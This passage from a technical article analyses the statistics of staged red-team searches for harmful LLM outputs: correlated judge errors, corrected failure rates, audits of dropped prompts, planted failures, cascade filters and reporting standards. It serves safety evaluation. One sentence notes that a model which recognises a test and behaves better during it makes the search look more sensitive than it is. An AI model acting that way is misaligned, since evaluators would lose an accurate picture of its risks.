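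Timm and colleagues flag a response only if its automated scores for compliance, relevance and harmful content all pass their thresholds. This keeps false alarms low but adds misses, which matter most in the first stage, where an attack needs at least four detected successes on eight requests to continue. If an attack works on six of eight biology requests and the evaluator misses each success with a 33% probability, the attack has about a 30% chance of failing this stage.

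### How much a second judge adds

A second judge can reduce false reports or misses, depending on how the team combines the verdicts. Suppose each judge always flags 0.5% of benign prompts and never flags 10% of failing ones, and that sampling causes no further errors. The table compares the case where the judges' errors are independent with the case where each judge shares half of its errors with the other.

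| Rule for reporting | Errors shared | False reports | Failing prompts found | FPR | MDR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One judge | – | 500 | 90 | 85% | 10% |
| Both judges flag | None beyond chance | 2.5 | 81 | 3% | 19% |
| Both judges flag | Half | 250 | 85 | 75% | 15% |
| Either judge flags | None beyond chance | 997 | 99 | 91% | 1% |
| Either judge flags | Half | 749 | 95 | 89% | 5% |

If the two judges' errors are independent, requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false reports but misses more failures. But to get the FPR down to 10%, the second judge must repeat no more than about 2% of the first judge's recurring false alarms. The evidence suggests real judges share far more of their errors than that.

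In the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, judges that were right on 51 to 59% of all responses were right on only 17 to 30% of those that every other judge had got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have been the same on both sets. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models agreed with their reference on 88.1% of responses, slightly less often than the best single model, which agreed on 89.3%.

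Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in more detail, though not in safety judgments. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

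The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information follows from the design effect used earlier for related prompts:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

With that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have achieved. People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so the exact numbers may not apply to safety verdicts.

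Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Rewording one judge's instructions is a weaker check than adding a second judge. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used three wordings whose verdicts agreed well, but cautions that the three may still share systematic errors.

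Disagreement between judges doesn't prove that their errors are independent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often give different verdicts on the same input, and that how much they disagree depends on the safety criterion. The judges may use different thresholds and still miss the same hard cases.

A second judge is probably most useful for preventing misses. The team could keep testing any prompt that either judge flags repeatedly, and have people read the final list. In the table, that list has 844 to 1,096 prompts, and reading them is a small job compared with generating hundreds of thousands of outputs. With perfect readers, the MDR would be 1% if the judges' errors were independent and 5% if the judges shared half of them, compared with 10% for one judge.

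### Correcting the total doesn't correct the list

Another remedy is to measure the judge's errors and allow for them in the statistics. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for a test of whether a model's overall failure rate is below a tolerance τ. If the judge has recall *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, a model that fails at exactly the tolerated rate gets harmful verdicts on a share

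$$\tau' = f + (s-f)\,\tau$$

of its outputs. The test has four steps.

1. People label a small calibration set of outputs. The judge labels the same outputs, which gives estimates of *s* and *f*.
2. The team uses these estimates to convert τ into τ′.
3. The judge labels a much larger set of outputs.
4. The team certifies the model only if the share of harmful verdicts is below τ′ by a safety margin.

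The margin allows for chance variation in the large set and for uncertainty about *s* and *f*. With *n* outputs in the large set, and *n*₁ harmful and *n*₀ harmless outputs in the calibration set, it is

$$z\sqrt{\frac{\tau'(1-\tau')}{n} + \frac{\tau^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\tau)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

where *z* is 1.645 for a 5% risk of certifying a model that fails too often. In simulations with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the test kept to its 5% risk. It would have certified good models more often if *s* and *f* had been known exactly, and Feng, Shen and colleagues prove that this cost of estimation is unavoidable for their method.

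When failures are rare, certifying a model with a judge can take far more human labels than certifying it without one. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 0.1% and the judge has a recall of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The judge flags as harmful 2.000% of outputs from a model that never fails and 2.095% from one that fails at the tolerated rate. To have even a 50% chance of certifying the model that never fails, the team needs about 59,000 human-labelled harmless outputs, however many outputs the judge labels. Without the judge, people could certify the same model by reading about 3,000 outputs and finding no harm.

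Feng, Shen and colleagues give an exact condition for when the judge is worth using. When failures are rare and the judge has high recall, its false-alarm rate must be roughly lower than the model's failure rate. They also warn that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare or the calibration set is very small. Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false alarms from the total but doesn't add back the misses.

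Both methods correct a total, and a team can know the total exactly without knowing which prompts fail. In the example with recurring errors, 590 of the 100,000 prompts look harmful. If the team knows that the judge always flags 0.5% of benign prompts and recognises 90% of failing ones, it can calculate the true failing share:

$$\frac{0.0059 - 0.005}{0.9 - 0.005} \approx 0.001$$

The team knows that about 100 prompts fail, with 90 of them among the 590 flagged prompts and ten among the other 99,410. If those 90 have the same verdict records as the 500 recurring false alarms, the calculation can't separate the two groups, and someone has to read the outputs.

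## Can the error rates be checked in a real campaign?

A team can check its FPR directly by reading the reported prompts and counting the false ones. The missed failures are among the roughly 99,900 prompts that nobody looks at again, so the team can only calculate the missed-discovery rate. The calculation requires the share of failing prompts, π, and the rates of harmful verdicts on benign and on failing prompts. If the rate varies among failing prompts, the calculation requires the distribution of those rates. In a real campaign, the team has to estimate all of these inputs.

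### Estimating the inputs from the first stage

SMART makes its estimates once, after the first stage. In the Gaussian version that Wang and colleagues use, the steps are as follows.

1. Estimate π and the noise level from the first reading of every item.
2. Fit a distribution of signal strengths that would explain those readings.
3. Delete the strengths that are too small to detect at that π, and rescale the rest.
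4. Use the result to calculate T at every later stage, without updating it.

For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the cutoff in the third step is the larger of √(2 ln(1/π)) and 1.5. When π is 0.001, the cutoff is 3.7. The formula builds in the assumption that signals are stronger when they appear to be rarer.

Wang and colleagues don't update the estimates because refitting at every stage would be slow and because the later readings come only from undecided items, which are a biased sample. In the running example, the simple rule leaves about 81 failing prompts among some 7,800 undecided ones after four draws, or 1%. A team that re-estimated π from these prompts and kept the prompts' earlier verdicts in L would count the first four draws twice and set π ten times too high.

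A team can roughly estimate π from yes/no verdicts. After four draws on every prompt, about 34 prompts have at least three harmful verdicts, and about three of those should be benign. A failing prompt has a 5/16 probability of getting at least three, so dividing the other 31 by 5/16 gives an estimate of about 100 failing prompts. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 19, provided the team already knows that failing prompts get harmful verdicts half the time.

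Learning that rate is harder, and estimating it from the highest-scoring candidates can badly overstate it. To simulate later stages of the drug-screening example, Wang and colleagues took the strongest 0.07% of compounds and used their average as the strength of an active one. It was 4.3 standard deviations above the inactive average, but the top 0.07% of pure noise would average about 3.5. With verdicts, this method is useless. If all 100,000 prompts were benign, the 100 with the most harmful verdicts in four draws would still average about 51% harmful, and the team would conclude that it had found prompts that fail half the time. Fresh draws on those 100 prompts would bring the rate back down to 2%.

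Wang and colleagues warn that signals can't be too rare or too weak, because reliable estimates of the error rates need a relatively large number of reports. Weak failures are the more worrying case for a red team. Suppose 1,000 of the prompts assumed benign get harmful verdicts on 5% of draws, which is above the team's harm threshold. After four draws, they add about 96 to the 7,547 prompts with one harmful verdict, but that total varies by about 83 through chance alone. They add only about 11 to the 268 prompts with two. The team would probably estimate the benign verdict rate at 2.03% instead of 2% and not notice that it had 1,100 failing prompts instead of 100.

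### Which wrong inputs do harm?

The simple rule's condition for dropping a prompt, L ≤ γ, doesn't involve π, but its bar for reporting one does. If the team takes π to be 0.01 when it is really 0.001, the bar for reporting falls from 8,991 to 891. A prompt that only just reaches the lower bar is benign with probability

$$T = \frac{0.999}{0.999 + 0.001 \times 891} = 0.53$$

Most reported prompts have stronger records than that, but the list as a whole is still less reliable. The table shows the effect in the running example when only one input is wrong.

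| Team assumes | Truth | Result with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| π = 0.01 | 0.001 | About 31 false reports instead of 3, for an FPR of 25% |
| π = 0.0001 | 0.001 | About two more draws on each failing prompt |
| Failing prompts get harmful verdicts on 50% of draws | 30% | 24% of failing prompts lost after four draws |
| Failing prompts get harmful verdicts on 30% of draws | 50% | More than 700,000 draws instead of 453,500 |

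Guessing low is safer in both cases. A low guess for π adds almost no draws overall, because only the few prompts that look harmful need extra ones. But a low guess for the failing verdict rate adds many, because the team then needs at least seven safe verdicts on every benign prompt before dropping it.

The pooled rule's dropping threshold contains π, but its effect nearly cancels when π is small. In that case, 1 − T is close to πL and the threshold allows an average 1 − T of about πγ, so the rule in effect requires an average L of at most γ. With π set at 0.01 instead of 0.001, the team would drop 953 of the tied prompts at the fourth stage instead of 925, and the expected loss would rise from 9.3 failing prompts to 9.4.

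### Auditing the dropped prompts

A team that doesn't trust its inputs can retest a random sample of the prompts it dropped. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that this kind of check is necessary for any filter that passes some items on for review and discards the rest. If people label only the items that passed, the labels will be the same whether none or all of the discarded items were relevant. A red team has some verdicts on the prompts it dropped, but it can interpret them only by using the rates it is trying to check.

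The size of the audit depends on how many missed failures the team wants to rule out. Suppose *m* failing prompts are hidden among *N* dropped ones. A random audit of *n* prompts overlooks all of them with probability of at most (1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team needs

$$n = N\left(1 - 0.05^{1/m}\right)$$

If ten of the 99,900 dropped prompts are failures, an audit needs a random sample of about 25,900 prompts, or 26% of the pool, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the audit finds none, the team can say with 95% confidence that it missed fewer than ten. The last column of the table gives the corresponding upper limit on the share of failures missed, assuming readers have confirmed 90 failing prompts on the list.

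| Missed failures to rule out | Prompts to audit | Share of the pool | Limit on the share missed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 or more | 45,000 | 45% | 4% |
| 10 or more | 25,900 | 26% | 9% |
| 20 or more | 13,900 | 14% | 17% |
| 50 or more | 5,800 | 6% | 35% |
| 100 or more | 2,900 | 3% | 52% |

Even if an audit of 2,900 prompts came back clean, the team could still have missed half of all failures. A cleverer design can't help much, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower bound that holds even if the auditor chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier results. To rule out ten failures at the same confidence, with a 95% chance of success when there are none, an audit needs at least about 9,000 prompts.

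An audit is also much better at detecting missed failures than at confirming that the MDR is 10%. If the team has missed ten failures, an audit of 25,900 prompts will find two or three on average. If it finds three, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the pool had held at most 27 failures, which means the team had missed up to 23% of all failures.

These figures assume that retests are always correct. If each retest is a single draw, it exposes a failing prompt from the running example only half the time, and the team has to retest 52% of the pool. Running the simple rule again from L = 1 catches 93% of such prompts. The audit then covers about 27,700 prompts and takes about 126,000 draws, which adds 28% to the cost of the campaign. The old verdicts can't count towards the retest because the team dropped these prompts for having safe verdicts. For prompts that produce harm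 on only 5% of draws, four new draws each are far too few, even with a perfect judge. If the pool contained ten such prompts, retesting all 99,900 prompts would have only an 87% chance of exposing at least one of them. If the judge consistently overlooks a certain kind of harm, the audit needs a different judge or human readers.

The team also has to finalize its dropping rule before it sees the audit results. If it finds three misses and changes the rule to catch them, it needs a fresh audit sample to certify the new rule.

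Lawyers and medical researchers already work this way. In technology-assisted review, software ranks a large collection of documents and people read only the part most likely to be relevant. They can then sample the unread part to see what the search missed, which is called elusion sampling. According to *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026), most rules for ending such a review aim at a target recall, the share of relevant documents found. The paper proposes stopping once the documents found so far answer the reader's question, such as whether a medical test is accurate enough for some purpose. This gave comparable results with far fewer documents. A red team could do the same if it only has to decide whether to release a model, since 20 serious failures may be enough to decide, but it would have to keep searching if it planned to fix every failure.

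Auditing suspicious prompts more heavily can find more misses per retest. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, compared seven ways of choosing 200 texts to check from the output of DistilBERT, a small language model that labelled reviews as positive or negative. On one dataset, a random sample contained about 17 errors, and a sample weighted by the model's confidence contained 85. Adjusting for each text's chance of selection keeps the estimate of overall accuracy unbiased. But another method, guided by the entropy of the predictions, found only 3.5 errors where random sampling found 16. DistilBERT was wrong on about 8% of that dataset, so errors were not rare.

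A red team would need information beyond the verdicts to tell which dropped prompts are more likely to be failing. The simple rule drops every prompt just after its L crosses 0.1, so a prompt dropped after four safe verdicts is almost as likely to be failing as one dropped after nine safe verdicts and one harmful verdict. Graded harm scores, or similarity to prompts that did fail, might distinguish them.

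### Planting known failures

A team can check for missed failures with far less effort by hiding known failures in the prompt set and counting how many the search finds. If the search finds all of 29 planted failures, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of prompts like them. But the simple rule misses 6.7% of failing prompts even under ideal conditions, so it will probably miss at least one of the 29. If it misses seven of 100 planted failures, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 12.7%. If it misses 20 of 300, the limit falls just below 10%.

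The planted prompts may not resemble the hidden ones, because known failures usually come from earlier searches, which find the frequent and recognisable ones first. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly point out that relevant items taken from the part of a collection that passed the filter don't represent relevant items in general. If the planted prompts fail on half of their draws and the hidden ones on a tenth, the search will do well on the test, but its first cut will drop 66% of the hidden ones even with a perfect judge. Rewording known failures adds variety, but the result then covers only rewordings produced in the same way.

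Planted failures are most useful if the team spreads them over several harm probabilities and kinds of harm and reports the miss rate for each. The team should also exclude them from its calculations. Adding 300 planted failures to the running example would raise the estimated π from 0.001 to about 0.004. Under the pooled rule, their low T values would also let weak candidates onto the list, which could then exceed the FPR ceiling once the team removed the planted prompts.

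### Filters with a calibrated cutoff

Database researchers face a similar problem when they use language models to search millions of records. Running the best model on every record costs too much, so a cheaper model, the proxy, scores them all first. Records with high scores pass, those with low scores fail, and the expensive model, the oracle, decides the rest. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) describes such a cascade, in which the user sets a target for accuracy, precision or recall. For a red team, the proxy could be a classifier that reads only the prompt, and the oracle could be 50 draws scored by a careful judge.

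The team sets the cutoffs from a sample of prompts that the oracle has labelled. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) explains that a cutoff with 90% recall on the sample may have lower true recall. *ACTIS* (Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts the lower cutoff at the bottom of the scale, where the filter drops nothing, and raises it in steps. It tests at each step whether recall is still above the target and stops at the first failure. Recall can only fall as the cutoff rises, so this order of testing needs no correction for the number of cutoffs tried. The aim is for both recall and precision to meet their targets with 95% probability, which is a stronger guarantee for a single campaign than SMART's limits on averages.

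Some methods do not meet such guarantees. Marchant and colleagues ran existing methods on 42 benchmarks with a 95% target. LOTUS violated its guarantee on 90.5% of them and ScaleDoc on 64.3%, and the worst shortfalls exceeded 70 percentage points. The causes included trying many cutoffs without correcting for it and using approximations that fail when one class is rare. ACTIS and an extension of the method from *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* had no certified violations.

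Calibration requires many labels when failures are rare. To certify 90% recall, a team needs at least 29 failing prompts in its labelled sample, all above the cutoff. At a π of 0.001, a uniform sample would need about 29,000 prompts to include that many failures, slightly more than the audit for ten misses requires. ACTIS therefore samples informative records more heavily, as did the earlier method SUPG, which *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) summarises. If the proxy scores are accurate probabilities, the best sampling weights for a recall target are proportional to the square roots of the scores.

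Suppose the proxy gives 1,000 prompts a 9% chance of failing and the other 99,000 a 0.01% chance. With square-root weights, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 42 failing prompts, compared with about two under uniform sampling. But nearly all of them would come from the 1,000 high-scoring prompts, and we need to know how many failures are among the other 99,000. If the proxy were wrong and the low-scoring group held 50 failures instead of ten, the sample would have a 46% chance of containing none of them. In that case, a sound method would require more labels from below the cutoff before certifying it.

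Marchant and colleagues also measure recall against the oracle, so a failure that the oracle overlooks doesn't count as missed. A cascade seems a reasonable way to save draws in the first stage, but the team still needs to audit what it drops.

### What an empty list shows

A search may also find nothing. Kaur measures what a clean result is worth by comparing how probable it is under two harm rates for the model. With 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the likelihood ratio is

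$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} = 0.77$$

A ratio of 1 would provide no evidence for either rate. A reader who started with even odds between the two rates would still give the higher one a 44% chance after a clean result. The calculation treats the 520 prompts as approximately independent trials, so a clean result is even weaker evidence if many of them share a template.

The same benchmark is quite informative about common failures. Finding no harm in 520 independent trials is almost 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%. That result also puts a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate for prompts like those in the benchmark.

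A staged search of 100,000 prompts would give much stronger evidence, as long as failing prompts behave as the team assumes. In the running example, the simple rule finds each failing prompt with 93% probability, so if there were two, the chance of missing both would be below 0.5%. If readers reject every report, the set probably contains at most one such prompt. But a prompt that gets harmful verdicts on 5% of draws has only about a 0.12% chance of being reported. Even if the set contained 1,000 of these, there would be about a 30% chance that none were reported.

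An empty list therefore means little unless the team knows how often its procedure finds a failure that exists. Kaur suggests measuring this with a positive control, a reference model known to have the harmful capability. The team also needs to know how often the procedure finds harm in an acceptable model. If the two rates are equal, however high, a clean result is no evidence that the tested model is acceptable. If a model recognises the test and behaves better during it, the procedure will look more sensitive than it is.

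### What a report should disclose

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on each other. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes this information, along with the unit of analysis, the number of outputs per prompt and the result of the positive control. A report on a staged search needs several more details, because the error rates depend on decisions made during the search.

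| The report should give | So that a reader can check |
|---|---|
| The definition of harm, the harm threshold, the model version and the sampling settings | What counts as a failing prompt |
| Both error ceilings and the decision rule, including how it breaks ties, all fixed in advance | Whether the team changed the rules after seeing results |
| The numbers of prompts dropped, reported and undecided at each stage | Whether undecided prompts count as missed |
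| π, the verdict rates and the data behind them | The thresholds and every T |
| The judge's error rates and the size of the human-labelled sample | Whether the verdict rates are plausible |
| The number of templates and the correlation within them | How far one campaign may stray from the average |
| The size of the audit, the draws per retest, the judge used and the failures found | The limit on missed failures |
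| Planted failures found and lost, by harm probability and kind of harm | Which failures the search can find |

The size of the human-labelled sample matters because the judge's measured error rates are uncertain, as in the test by Feng, Shen and colleagues. The most useful addition would be a file with the number of harmful and safe verdicts for each prompt. The team could leave out the prompts and outputs to avoid spreading anything dangerous. Readers could then recalculate the list with their own assumptions. For example, a prompt with three harmful verdicts in three draws has a 6% chance of being benign if π is 0.001, but a 39% chance if π is 0.0001.
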